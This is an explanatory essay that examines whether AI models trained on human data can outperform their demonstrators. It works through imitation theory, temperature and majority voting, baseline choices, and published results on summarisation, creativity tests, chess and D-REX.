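# Human Baselines for Claims That an AI System Surpasses the People It Learned From

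## The claim that human data sets a ceiling, and what a test of it needs

Most of the AI systems in wide use today began by imitating people. Developers collect a large amount of material that people wrote, labelled or played, and train a model until it predicts that material well. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, a chess model trained this way predicts the next move of a recorded game, and an image classifier predicts the label a person gave a photograph. The people who supplied the material are the *demonstrators*, and a model that has learned only by predicting what they would produce is an *imitator*.

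The human-level ceiling claim is that a system that learns from human data cannot do better than humans. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of the field, describes how an agent that merely mimics an expert could ever match or outperform that expert as a "common point of confusion". Some well-known researchers hold some form of the ceiling claim, and others think it is plainly false. Much of their disagreement comes from the word "humans", which may refer to the average demonstrator, the best demonstrator, the best expert alive, or an expert who works with the same time and tools as the machine.

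### Imitation, temperature, selection and trial and error

During imitation training, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of each example. Training then penalises the model more when it gave less probability to what the person did. The standard penalty is called cross-entropy. The penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If three out of five demonstrators answer A to a question and two answer B, the ideal imitator assigns 60% to A and 40% to B.

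A setting called temperature controls how an answer is drawn from those probabilities. Usually, a temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1, the imitator in this example answers A 60% of the time, like a demonstrator picked at random. At T = 0.5 it answers A about 69% of the time, at T = 0.1 about 98%, and near zero it almost always gives the most common answer. The model itself stays the same throughout. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transcendence* that sampling at a low temperature amounts to taking a majority vote among the demonstrators.

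Best-of-N selection means drawing N answers and keeping one. Choosing by a vote among the draws has an effect close to that of a low temperature. Using a checker that can recognise a correct answer, such as a program that verifies proofs, is much more powerful because it can pick out answers that the imitator seldom gives. For example, an answer with a probability of 5% turns up at least once in 50 draws about 92% of the time.

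Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model acts, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. The reward may come from people who rate the model's answers, as in much of the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot, or from an outcome, such as winning a game or producing a proof that passes a checker. After this training, the model no longer purely imitates people, so whether its results count for or against the ceiling claim is a separate question.

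### The case for a ceiling

The best-known recent statement of this claim is in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver, then at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton. They write that imitating humans is enough to reproduce many human capabilities competently, but that the approach "in isolation has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence". They limit this to "many important topics and tasks".

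They argue first that developers have already used up most of the human data that could improve a strong system, or soon will have, and that this data by definition lacks new theorems and scientific breakthroughs. Their second argument is a thought experiment. An agent that learned to reason from human thoughts of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by spirits, and one that learned from the thoughts of 300 years ago would explain it by Newton's mechanics. People moved from each way of thinking to the next by testing ideas against the world, and a system that could not do this would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". Their example of the alternative is AlphaProof, a DeepMind theorem prover that started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proof system.

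Silver and Sutton also describe a second ceiling, which applies to reinforcement learning when people supply the rewards. Raters who judge an answer before its consequences are known cannot reward a strategy they fail to appreciate. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, illustrates this with the 2016 match between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Human experts took the program's 37th move in the second game for a mistake, so human raters might well have marked it down, but it later proved a key to the win. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue learning from experience. According to The Decoder, in *Google DeepMind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, some DeepMind researchers and many at Anthropic and OpenAI still believe that language models can go a long way.

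In research on robots and game-playing agents, "ceiling" has a narrower sense. In *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it is the quality of the expert's demonstrations, which limits even a perfect imitator. In *FetchMan* (2026), a project on humanoid robots, a simulated robot learned by copying a scripted controller. As the number of demonstrations grew from 5,000 to 150,000, the robot's success rate levelled off below the controller's. The controller switched between phases of the task using a hidden index that the robot could not observe, so more demonstrations could not teach the robot when to switch. Reinforcement learning with a single reward for success then took the robot past that plateau. This is good evidence that copying can stop improving with more demonstrations, but the robot copied a single software controller, whereas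 a language model learns from many people who know different things.

For many demonstrators there is a version of the claim that one can prove. Zhang and colleagues imagine k demonstrators, each equally likely to have answered any given question, and an imitator with unlimited data that reproduces the mixture of their answers exactly. Its expected score is then the mean of theirs:

R = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k

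This imitator performs as well as the average demonstrator, so it never beats the best one. The result depends on the imitator sampling directly from the learned probabilities and on every demonstrator being equally likely to answer any given question. People who deny the ceiling mostly dispute one of these two conditions.

### The case against

Tom Cunningham, then at the Integrity Institute, worked through the ways in which the ceiling could fail. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, derives five of them from a simple model of questions and answers:

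1. Noise. People give inconsistent answers, and a model that reliably gives the average answer has a smaller error than the average person.
2. Specialisation. People tend to write about what they know, so a model that predicts the typical answer will discuss water like a hydrologist and insects like an entomologist (and astrology, he adds, like an astrologer).
3. Interpolation. If one person has learned how one factor affects an outcome and a second person has learned the effect of another, a model that has fitted both people's answers can handle a question that needs both factors, which neither of them can.
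4. Priors. A model may bring better starting assumptions to the same observations and so find a regularity that people missed.
5. Tacit knowledge. People can often recognise a persuasive text or an attractive picture without being able to make one. A model that has learned to predict their judgments can search for whatever would score highest.

The first two are well supported by theory. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, note that a language model learns to mimic a group rather than a person, and they give a condition for gains from specialisation. With two experts, the imitator can outperform both only if the expert more likely to write about a question also tends to answer it better. Cunningham had no clear-cut example of the fourth mechanism from language models, and when he wrote, he called the evidence for superhuman performance in general "unclear".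 Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, had already concluded that human performance is not an upper limit for a model, because a model sees far more text than any person does and because reinforcement learning lets people teach by judging answers instead of demonstrating them. The second reason partly supports Silver and Sutton, since it relies on more than imitation.

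Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, makes a different argument, that the training task of predicting a text can be harder than producing it. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the two primes. To predict the primes from the product, a model would have to factor the number. Predicting the results section of a scientific paper can also be harder than writing it, because the writers only had to record what happened. Some text on the internet is not a product of human skill, such as games between chess engines, and a model that predicted those moves perfectly would play as well as the engines do.

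Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares carried this further in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the website of their 2025 book. They imagine an AI that has read only texts from before 1601 and must predict the positions of Mars that the astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded in his journal. Brahe never found the laws of planetary motion, but training would strengthen any part of the model that worked out how planets move, because that part would predict the journal better. They conclude that learning to predict humans is enough, "in principle", to surpass them.

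This is nearly the same situation as Silver and Sutton's agent with its ancient physics, but the two sides draw opposite lessons from it. Cunningham explains how both could be right. Human text contains people's observations as well as their theories. If asked where Venus will be on 16 June, such a model should answer as a person of the time would. But if given the opening words of a record, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it should predict the observation, using whatever regularity it has found.

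Real models may not find such regularities. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post objected that one can infer little about the score a particular system will reach from the best possible score on a training task, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept the distinction. They write that modern language models look "not quite there yet" and mention studies in which models trained on orbital trajectories failed to apply Newtonian mechanics. The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, since Silver and Sutton forecast what imitation alone will achieve in practice, while Yudkowsky and Soares deny that there is any barrier in theory.

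### Which human?

A test would still need an agreed standard for whom the machine has to beat. In their sentence about imitation, Silver and Sutton don't define "superhuman intelligence". When they discuss training with human raters, they describe the limit in one passage as what the rater can appreciate and in another as "existing human knowledge", presumably everyone's combined. In their conclusion, they anticipate capabilities beyond those "possessed by any human", which sets the standard at the best individual. These standards are very far apart, since a rater may be an ordinary employee with a few minutes to spare, and no single person knows more than a small fraction of what humanity knows.

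The other side is no more exact about which humans it means. Yudkowsky opens by asking whether the difficulty of predicting text "caps out as human intelligence", or at the level of the smartest human who wrote any of it, which are two different baselines. Yudkowsky and Soares speak of surpassing "us", then add in a note that current systems do not seem general enough to beat the best humans at the most visionary research. Cunningham's title has only "Humans", but he distinguishes four senses of "superhuman". He thinks imitation can easily reach three of them, including a lower error than the best single person. He considers the fourth, beating the best answer anyone gives to each question, much harder. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) is more definite than most, since it places its "human-quality ceiling" for training data at the level of top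 humans, above a skilled undergraduate.

The choice of human baseline can decide whether a model appears to surpass people. Cunningham cites results on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, where a computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics scored about 40%, a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%, and the best model of the time scored 84%. In 2023 one could have accurately reported that AI had more than doubled the human score, using the student as the baseline, or that it had not yet reached it, using the medallist.

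### What a comparison has to specify

A result can bear on the ceiling claim only if the people who report it state five things.

1. The system. This covers the temperature, the number of draws, the means of choosing among them, and any reinforcement learning that followed the imitation.
2. The demonstrators: who they were, and how well they do on the task in question. The answer can change during development. Companies often train a language model further on answers that paid writers compose, and Cunningham notes that the model then predicts a particular set of people, who are mostly not experts.
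3. The human baseline, that is, which person or group the system has to beat, and whether they are among the demonstrators at all.
4. The score. If human labels serve as the answer key, a system that is right where the labellers were wrong loses marks for it, and the test cannot register superhuman performance except in the weak sense of greater consistency.
5. The test conditions, meaning the time, tools, attempts and incentives on each side. Cunningham discusses an experiment in which people preferred a model's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. The raters had explicit criteria, but as far as he could tell the human summarisers had no incentive to meet them, so the two sides may not have been attempting the same task.

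### Five people and a test

An invented example shows how much the baselines can differ even when everything else stays fixed. Five people take a long test of two-option questions. Each gives one fixed answer per question, and their errors are independent. Four are right 60% of the time and the fifth 75%. An ideal imitator then learns from all their answers.

At T = 1 the imitator in effect copies one of the five demonstrators at random, so its score is (4 × 60% + 75%) / 5 = 63%. This is the demonstrators' average score, which matches the formula above.

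At a temperature near zero it gives the majority answer. The majority is right when the fifth person and at least two of the others are right, with probability 0.75 × 0.8208, or when the fifth person is wrong and at least three of the others are right, with probability 0.25 × 0.4752. The total is about 73.4%, more than ten points above the average demonstrator and less than two below the best, who scores 75%. With information about who is most accurate, a weighted vote could beat the best demonstrator. If the fifth person's answer stood unless all four others disagreed with it, the score would be 76.3%.

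This depends heavily on the errors being independent. If the four weaker people shared all their misconceptions, they would always vote together and outvote the fifth, so the majority would be right only 60% of the time, worse than copying someone at random. Abreu and colleagues warn that non-experts often share misconceptions.

The *pooled baseline* counts a question as solved if any of the five people solved it. All five are wrong with probability 0.4⁴ × 0.25, or 0.64%, so the pooled score is about 99.4%, far above anything the vote can reach. With a perfect checker and enough draws, best-of-N selection would also get the imitator to 99.4%. But on two-option questions, coin flips checked the same way would also reach that score. Five people guessing at random would have a pooled score of 96.9%, so most of the 99.4% comes from the test's format.

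The last two baselines depend on facts that the five answer sheets do not contain. Suppose a sixth person, who never took part, is right 90% of the time. She is the *best living expert*, and the imitator, at 73.4%, falls well short of her even though it outscores four of the five people it learned from. Or suppose the fifth person had one minute per question, and would have scored 85% with an hour and a good library. If the system also had an hour and a library, the *matched expert* scores 85%, and an imitator that reached 80% would beat everyone who produced its data but still score below the matched expert.

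## The average demonstrator

The average demonstrator baseline is the mean score of the people who produced the training data. Zhang and colleagues prove in a few lines that an ideal imitator, sampled at a temperature of 1, exactly matches this baseline, and readers can see where the proof uses each condition.

### Why plain imitation scores the mean

Suppose k demonstrators answer questions, and write fᵢ(y|x) for the probability that demonstrator i gives answer y to question x. For every question in the training data, one demonstrator picked at random supplies the answer. Answer y to question x then turns up with the frequency

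f̄(y|x) = (f₁(y|x) + f₂(y|x) + … + fₖ(y|x)) / k

A model that minimises cross-entropy, with unlimited data and no limit on what it can represent, learns f̄ exactly. Now let r(x, y) be the reward for giving answer y to question x, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A respondent's expected reward on a question is the probability of each answer times its reward, summed over the answers. For the imitator this is

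Σ_y f̄(y|x) · r(x, y) = (1/k) Σᵢ [ Σ_y fᵢ(y|x) · r(x, y) ]

The bracket on the right is demonstrator i's expected reward, so the imitator's expected reward on that question is the mean of the demonstrators' expected rewards. Averaged over the questions in a test, the imitator's expected score is the mean of the demonstrators' expected scores. A mean cannot exceed its largest term, so some demonstrator always has an expected score at least as high as the imitator's. This is Proposition 1 of the paper.

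The proof makes no assumption about the subject, the reward or the choice of test questions. It already assumes unlimited data, so more data cannot change the result. The ideal imitator's performance exactly equals the demonstrators' mean, so if all the demonstrators are equally good, it ties with the best of them.

The factor 1/k comes from assuming that all demonstrators are equally likely. Zhang and colleagues leave the unequal case to future work and say that an imitator might beat its best demonstrator there. The proof also assumes that each answer is scored separately. The formula therefore does not cover games or long texts, where one choice leads to the next and an imitator can begin like one demonstrator and continue like another.

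### The average score and the score of the average

People also use "the average human" to mean the average of everyone's answers. Suppose three people guess 80, 110 and 125 for a quantity whose true value is 100. Their squared errors are 400, 100 and 625, with a mean of 375. But their average guess is 105, which has a squared error of only 25.

Cunningham builds two of his four senses of "superhuman" on this difference. Write a for the correct answer to a question, c for the computer's answer, hᵢ for the answer of person i out of n, and E for the average over questions. The computer is superhuman in the weak sense if

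E[(a − c)²] ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ E[(a − hᵢ)²]

and in the medium sense if

E[(a − c)²] ≤ E[(a − (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ)²]

The weak inequality compares the computer's error with the mean of the individual errors, and the medium one compares it with the error of the averaged answer. In the example, a computer that guessed 112 would have a squared error of 144, so it would pass the weak test (144 against 375) and fail the medium one (144 against 25).

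The medium test is always at least as hard as the weak one, because the mean of the squared errors (the weak threshold) equals the squared error of the average guess (the medium threshold) plus the variance of the guesses. Here that is 375 = 25 + 350. The more people disagree, the further apart the two thresholds are. If they all make much the same mistake, the thresholds are nearly equal. For example, guesses of 120, 125 and 130 give about 642 for the weak test and 625 for the medium one.

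An imitator that repeats one of the three original guesses at random has an expected squared error of 375, which equals the weak threshold, as Proposition 1 implies. To reach the medium threshold, someone has to average many of its answers. Lowering the temperature would not help here, because the three guesses are equally common. Answers to multiple-choice questions cannot be averaged, so the majority vote replaces the average, as it did in the five-person test.

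Cunningham adds that the medium threshold can be above or below the best individual. The average guess of 105 is more accurate than any of the three individual guesses, but if the three people had guessed 100, 130 and 130, the average of 120 would have been less accurate than the first person's guess. A claim that a system beats "the average human" therefore means little unless we know whether the testers averaged people's scores or their answers.

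### Who the demonstrators of a language model are

Proposition 1 assumes a fixed list of demonstrators, but nobody has such a list for a language model. The demonstrators might be everyone who wrote text on the web, the paid writers whose answers companies use in later training, or, for a particular question, the people who tend to write about its topic.

Cunningham's point about specialisation favours the last of these, and an invented example shows how large the effect can be. A hydrologist and an entomologist each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 50% in the other's, so each scores 70% on a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields. If each had written half of the training answers in each field, an ideal imitator at T = 1 would also score 70%. But if each wrote 80% of the answers in their own field, the imitator would score 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%,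 twelve points above either of them. This would not require a lower temperature or any selection among answers, because the specialist wrote most of the training answers in each field.

Cunningham gives the example of a model that learns to spot tumours from scans. A paediatric radiologist labelled the children's scans and a veterinary radiologist labelled the animals' scans, so the trained model could outperform both radiologists. The wording of a question may also affect which demonstrators the model imitates. A blogger he quotes compares this to language, saying that a more Spanish question gets a more Spanish answer and a more intelligent question gets a more intelligent one.

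The same mechanism can make a model worse than the average person on topics where the people who write the most know the least. Cunningham suggests conspiracy theories, partisan politics and pseudoscience as likely cases. If the hydrologist and the entomologist had each written 80% of the answers in the *other's* field, the imitator would score 58%.

Cunningham notes that further training on paid writers' answers improves results on most benchmarks, but he suspects that the model loses some of the niche information that only experts supply. He does not measure this loss.

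Researchers cannot test the people who wrote the web, so studies use stand-ins for the average demonstrator. Some use the reference answers that come with a benchmark, and others recruit people online. The two best-studied cases, summaries and creativity tests, show how much the choice of stand-in matters.

### Summaries

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), a paper from OpenAI, compares language models directly with the people they learned from. The models were trained on Reddit posts whose writers had added a one- or two-sentence summary. The dataset had 123,169 posts after filtering. For each test post, hired labellers saw a model's summary next to the poster's and chose the better one. The posters' summaries came from many different people, so the model's share of wins measures it against a typical demonstrator, and 50% means a tie.

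A model trained only to predict the posters' summaries, after general training on text, won 43% of the time. It fell short of its average demonstrator even though the researchers sampled it at a temperature of zero, which had worked better than higher settings. They point out that the usual training penalty does not distinguish serious errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as the choice between two synonyms.

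They then trained other models on human judgments. Labellers compared pairs of summaries, a reward model learned to predict which one they would prefer, and reinforcement learning adjusted the summariser to score highly with the reward model. A summariser a tenth of the size of the imitator won 61% of its comparisons with the posters' summaries. A larger one still won about 65% after a correction for length, made because the models had learned to write longer summaries. Labellers gave 45% of the larger model's summaries the top mark of 7 out of 7, compared with 23% of the posters' summaries and 20% of those from an imitator of the same size.

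These models clearly beat the average demonstrator, but not through imitation alone. They drew on what Cunningham calls tacit knowledge, and his doubt about the human summarisers' incentives concerns this experiment. The posters summarised their own stories for other Reddit users, while the labellers judged how well a summary would inform someone who could not read the post. The researchers say that cost prevented them from collecting an equal amount of high-quality human summaries for comparison.

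The weakness of such a baseline is clearer in news summaries. Stiennon and colleagues also used a standard collection of articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, in which the reference summaries are the bullet points published with the articles online. Labellers preferred the first three sentences of the article, copied unchanged, to the reference, so these references are a poor measure of how well people can summarise.

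In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023; not the Zhang behind Proposition 1) took 100 articles from the CNN and *Daily Mail* collection and 100 from XSUM, a BBC collection in which the reference summary is the bold text that opens each article. Paid raters judged whether each summary was faithful to the article and scored its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. Pegasus and BRIO, two systems trained to reproduce the reference summaries, outscored them on all three measures in both collections. One would expect this if a model that writes high-probability text smooths out its demonstrators' errors, although the systems' earlier training on other text may explain part of it.

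The two imitators still shared their demonstrators' faults, however. Raters found only 37% of the BBC references faithful to the article, compared with 57% and 58% of the two systems' summaries. OpenAI's Instruct Davinci model, which was not trained on these references as far as the study describes, reached 97% with only an instruction. When the researchers added five of the BBC references to its prompt as examples, it fell to 77%.

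Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues then paid for better human work. They recruited six freelance writers, chose them by a qualifying round, and paid them $4 for each summary of about 50 words, which took 12 to 15 minutes. The raters' average scores, over both collections, were:

| Summaries | Faithful | Coherence (1–5) | Relevance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| References supplied with the benchmarks | 64% | 3.59 | 3.45 |
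| Freelance writers | 93% | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci | 98% | 4.26 | 4.40 |

The model was far ahead of the reference summaries, but only slightly ahead of the freelancers on two measures and slightly behind them on the third. The researchers then ran a blind comparison of 100 pairs, in which six annotators chose between the model's summary and a freelancer's. Overall, the annotators preferred the two equally often, and the researchers called them "on par". But this tie averages over annotators with quite different tastes, who hardly agreed with each other. Their agreement statistic was 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One annotator had also written summaries for the study and paraphrased heavily in them, yet chose the model's summaries 57% of the time, even though those copied more of the source text.

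The freelancers were not Instruct Davinci's demonstrators, so neither verdict strictly concerns the average demonstrator. They are the better stand-in, though, because they at least attempted the same task. The models in both studies date from 2022 or earlier, so the results do not show how current systems compare with professional writers.

### Creativity tests

Creativity tests compare models with members of the public, most of whom never knowingly helped train a model. For *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, Koivisto and Grassini (2023) paid 256 English speakers online to do the alternate uses task, which meant thinking of unusual uses for a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle, with 30 seconds for each. Three chatbots of early 2023, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, did the same task in 11 sessions each. Six people, who did not know that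 some answers came from machines, rated every idea from 1 to 5.

The chatbots' ideas averaged 2.91 and the humans' 2.47. The averages for each respondent's best idea per object were 3.61 and 3.18. An error in the analysis code affected the original statistics for best ideas, and *Author Correction* (Koivisto and Grassini, 2024) reduced the estimate of the chatbots' lead from 0.45 points to 0.40, which was still statistically significant. Part of the lead came from very poor human answers. In 7% of trials a person's best idea scored below 2, while no chatbot's best idea ever did. The chatbots stayed ahead when the researchers left out the weakest people.

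The "best humans" of the title received the highest rating for three of the four objects, all but the box. That comparison uses the best idea any of 256 people had for each object, a much harder standard to beat than any one person's ideas. The paper's summary table averages each respondent's best ideas over the four objects, and by that measure the top chatbot session scored 4.63 and the top person 4.25. On a second measure, which computes how remote in meaning an idea is from the object, the top person stayed narrowly ahead. The study shows that the chatbots passed the average participant, but its evidence that they did not pass the best one is more mixed than the title suggests.

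Other researchers thought that the instructions and the 30-second limit had put people at a disadvantage. In *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*, they repeated the experiment, first as it was and then with different instructions and a different time limit. The AI's average was higher both times, but in the second version its lead on best ideas was no longer significant. Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024), in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models…*, tested 151 people and GPT-4 on three such tasks and found GPT-4 ahead on each. The full title calls the models "more creative than humans", but this study also compared the AI with the average of a group.

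*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, January 2026), a much larger study, compared models with 100,000 English speakers on the Divergent Association Task. Participants name ten words as different in meaning from one another as possible, and a program scores the answer by the average distance in meaning between the words. The researchers collected 500 answers from each of a range of models released between January 2023 and June 2025.

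Several models, including GPT-4, beat the human average, but none reached the average of the top half of the people. That is a demanding standard, at about the 79th percentile in a bell-shaped distribution. GPT-4 at a high temperature averaged 85.6 points, higher than 72% of the people.

Raising the temperature improved GPT-4's score on this task, presumably because the majority's answer is of little use in a test that rewards words few people would put together. But the model often repeated itself across attempts. At the default settings, 70% of GPT-4's lists contained the word "microscope", while the most common word among the people, "car", appeared in 1.4% of theirs. The score doesn't reflect this repetition because each list is scored separately. A thousand people would produce a far more varied set of ideas than a thousand runs of the model, even if the average scores were equal.

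The choice of humans mattered here too. When the same researchers had GPT-4 write haikus and film synopses, human-written ones scored higher on a related measure of how widely a text ranges in meaning. The researchers suggest that the human writers were probably more skilled at writing than the general population that took the word test.

The study includes no model newer than June 2025, so it does not show how the systems of late 2026 perform. Scale alone may not close the gap. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* tested 35 models, from 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters, 700 times each on the same word test and found that gains shrank as models grew.

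## The best demonstrator

The best demonstrator baseline is the highest score that any single person reaches among those who produced the training data. Zhang and colleagues express it as a formal test. Write R(fᵢ) for demonstrator i's expected reward over a fixed set of test questions, and R(f̂) for the learner's expected reward over the same questions. The learner passes if

R(f̂) > max { R(f₁), R(f₂), …, R(fₖ) }

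Zhang and colleagues call this "transcendence". The formula averages each person's reward over the whole test before taking the largest, so the learner has to beat the best person's overall score but does not have to reach the pooled baseline. The rewards are expected values, or what a person would score on average over many attempts, so a lucky result does not make someone the best demonstrator.

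An ideal imitator sampled at a temperature of 1 can never pass, because Proposition 1 fixes its score at the demonstrators' mean.

### How an imitator can pass

Lowering the temperature can change the outcome. Zhang and colleagues prove that an ideal imitator passes at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if it would pass by always giving its most probable answer. This happens when the demonstrators' most common answer is right more often than the best demonstrator is.

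They illustrate this with two demonstrators who both usually choose badly. To use invented numbers, suppose a player can move left, right or to the centre, and only the centre is good. One demonstrator moves to the centre 45% of the time and left 55%, and the other moves to the centre 45% of the time and right 55%. In their combined data, 45% of moves are to the centre and 27.5% are to each side. At a low temperature, the imitator always moves to the centre, although each demonstrator does so less than half the time.

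An imitator can outscore its demonstrator even when it learns from only one person. Suppose someone answers four-option questions by guessing at random 40% of the time and giving the right answer otherwise. A quarter of the guesses are correct, so this person is right 70% of the time and gives each wrong answer 10% of the time. An imitator at a low temperature would score 100%.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that the method works for specialists. Suppose five specialists answer four-option questions spread evenly over five fields, and each is always right in one field and guesses in the other four. Each scores 20% + 80% × 25% = 40%. In the combined data, the right answer to any question appears 40% of the time and each wrong answer 20%, so the imitator again scores 100% at a low temperature. But if all the questions came from one field, the imitator would only tie that field's specialist,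 who would also score 100%.

The errors in these examples differ from person to person or from one attempt to the next. But real people also repeat the same mistakes, and then a low temperature can make the imitator worse, as it did in the five-person test when the four weaker people shared their misconceptions.

The researchers checked the theory on simulated data. Five artificial labellers sorted 10,000 examples into ten categories, each using a slightly wrong version of the correct rule. A model that learned from their labels beat the best labeller when the labellers differed greatly from each other and the temperature was low.

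### Chess players below a rating cap

Zhang and colleagues then tried this with human chess players. Their data came from the roughly one billion games recorded by Lichess, a free chess site, from January to October 2023. They trained three models only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. They therefore knew the best demonstrator's rating in advance, at least approximately.

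Each model, called a ChessFormer, had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The records included the moves and the result but no board, rules or player ratings. Nothing restricted the model to legal moves during play, and it lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

The researchers rated the models by having them play Stockfish, a strong open-source chess engine that can also play at weaker levels. To rate Stockfish's levels, they had it play several hundred games on Lichess against Maia, a family of bots that imitate human players. The ratings were about 1552 for level 1, 1842 for level 3 and 2142 for level 5. Each ChessFormer then played 100 games against each of these three levels, and the researchers repeated this at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5.

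At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though elsewhere the paper gives about 1450 for the 1000 model. By the usual rating formula, a player with a 450-point lead should score about 93%, counting a draw as half a win. The 1300 model's lead of about 200 points corresponds to about 76%. At higher temperatures the models did not pass their caps, as the theory predicts. The model trained on players up to 1500 did not pass its cap at any temperature.

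The ChessFormers played no people in this evaluation. Their ratings depend on a chain of comparisons between people and the Maia bots, the bots and Stockfish, and Stockfish and the ChessFormers. Even the weakest Stockfish level was stronger than the ChessFormers. An error in the chain could shift their ratings, but only a very large one would remove a lead of 450 points.

To see where the improvement came from, the researchers also took 100 games that the 1000 model had played at a temperature of 0.001 against Stockfish's lowest level. For every position they sampled 100 moves from the same model at a temperature of 1, and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move. The low temperature raised the average chance of winning from 37.8% to 39.95%, and the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The average gain of about two points was small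 but uneven. In most positions the temperature made little difference, and in a few it raised the chance of winning by more than five points. This fits the way weak players lose, by playing reasonably for most of the game and then making a serious blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, the most common move is usually not a blunder.

This majority vote is literal only early in the game. After about move 15, nearly every position is new, so the training data contain at most one human move for it. The model must estimate which move players of this kind would choose in a position that none of them has seen. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's internal representations place positions with similar winning chances near each other, which they take as a sign that it can generalise in this way.

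They attribute the 1500 model's failure to a lack of diversity in its training games. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. To test this, they sampled a million games from each dataset, found positions that had occurred more than 100 times, and measured how varied the players' moves were. Moves varied most in the dataset of players rated below 1000, less in the one below 1300, and least in the one below 1500. This supports their explanation, although common positions occur almost entirely in openings and endgames, so the measurement leaves out most of the middle game.

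The results do not rule out a simpler explanation. All three models ended up at about the same rating, and 1500 may be close to the limit for a network of this size that plays from a written record alone. A larger network, or one trained on players rated up to 2000, would help to separate these explanations, but the paper reports neither.

The researchers write that the effect gives no evidence that a model could find solutions "that a human expert would be incapable of devising", and they describe it as "just denoising of errors". The 1000 model presumably plays moves that its demonstrators often found themselves, but plays them more consistently.

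The Maia bots had already shown the same effect on Lichess. Each bot learned from players in a narrow band of ratings, which was 1100 to 1200 for Maia 1, 1500 to 1600 for Maia 5, and 1900 to 2000 for Maia 9. In a blog post on their paper, Zhang and colleagues say that Maia 1 consistently reaches about 1500, and that this was the main inspiration for their work. A bot rated 1500 is at least 300 points above every player in Maia 1's band and would be expected to score about 85% against the strongest of them. They also say that the average player on Lichess is rated about 1500.

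Maia 5 and Maia 9 would be a good test of the diversity explanation, which implies the gain should shrink as the demonstrators get stronger. Zhang and colleagues used both bots to calibrate Stockfish, but their paper does not give the bots' own ratings.

### The best demonstration and the best demonstrator

Much of the research on robots and video games uses a different baseline, the best demonstration. This is the best attempt in the training data, whereas the best demonstrator is the person with the highest average. If a player's ten games score 770 on average and the best of them scores 850, a learner that averages 800 has beaten the demonstrator but not the best demonstration.

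*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* notes that imitation learning generally does not aim to outperform the expert, and that the exceptions add other mechanisms to copying. One exception is D-REX, which Brown, Goo and Niekum designed to exceed a demonstrator without any information about scores (*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, 2019).

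D-REX first trains an imitator to copy the demonstrator's actions. The imitator then plays many times with different amounts of random noise added to its actions. Brown and colleagues assume that more noise means worse play, so they can rank the attempts by noise without a human judge. From this ranking, a second model learns a reward function that gives higher totals to the less noisy attempts. Reinforcement learning then trains a new player to maximise this reward. If crashes become more common as noise increases, for example, the learned reward will penalise crashes, and the new player can learn to crash less often than the demonstrator.

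The researchers tested it on two simulated robots and seven Atari video games. The demonstrators were not people, but software players that had gone through only part of their reinforcement learning, so that they still played badly. The average scores were:

| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Plain imitation | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (robot) | 1,029 | 1,168 | 944 | 2,072 |
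| HalfCheetah (robot) | 188 | 188 | −116 | 973 |
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 1,269 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59.0 | 29.8 | 94.7 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134.0 | 83.4 | 247.9 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14.0 | 8.6 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 770 | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 530 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 539 | 930 | 427 | 1,123 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks, all but Pong. Plain imitation beat the average demonstration in three tasks and the best one only in Q*bert. Since one software player produced all the demonstrations for a task, that player was also the best demonstrator, and the "average demonstration" column is the natural estimate of its skill. By that estimate, plain imitation beat the best demonstrator in three tasks.

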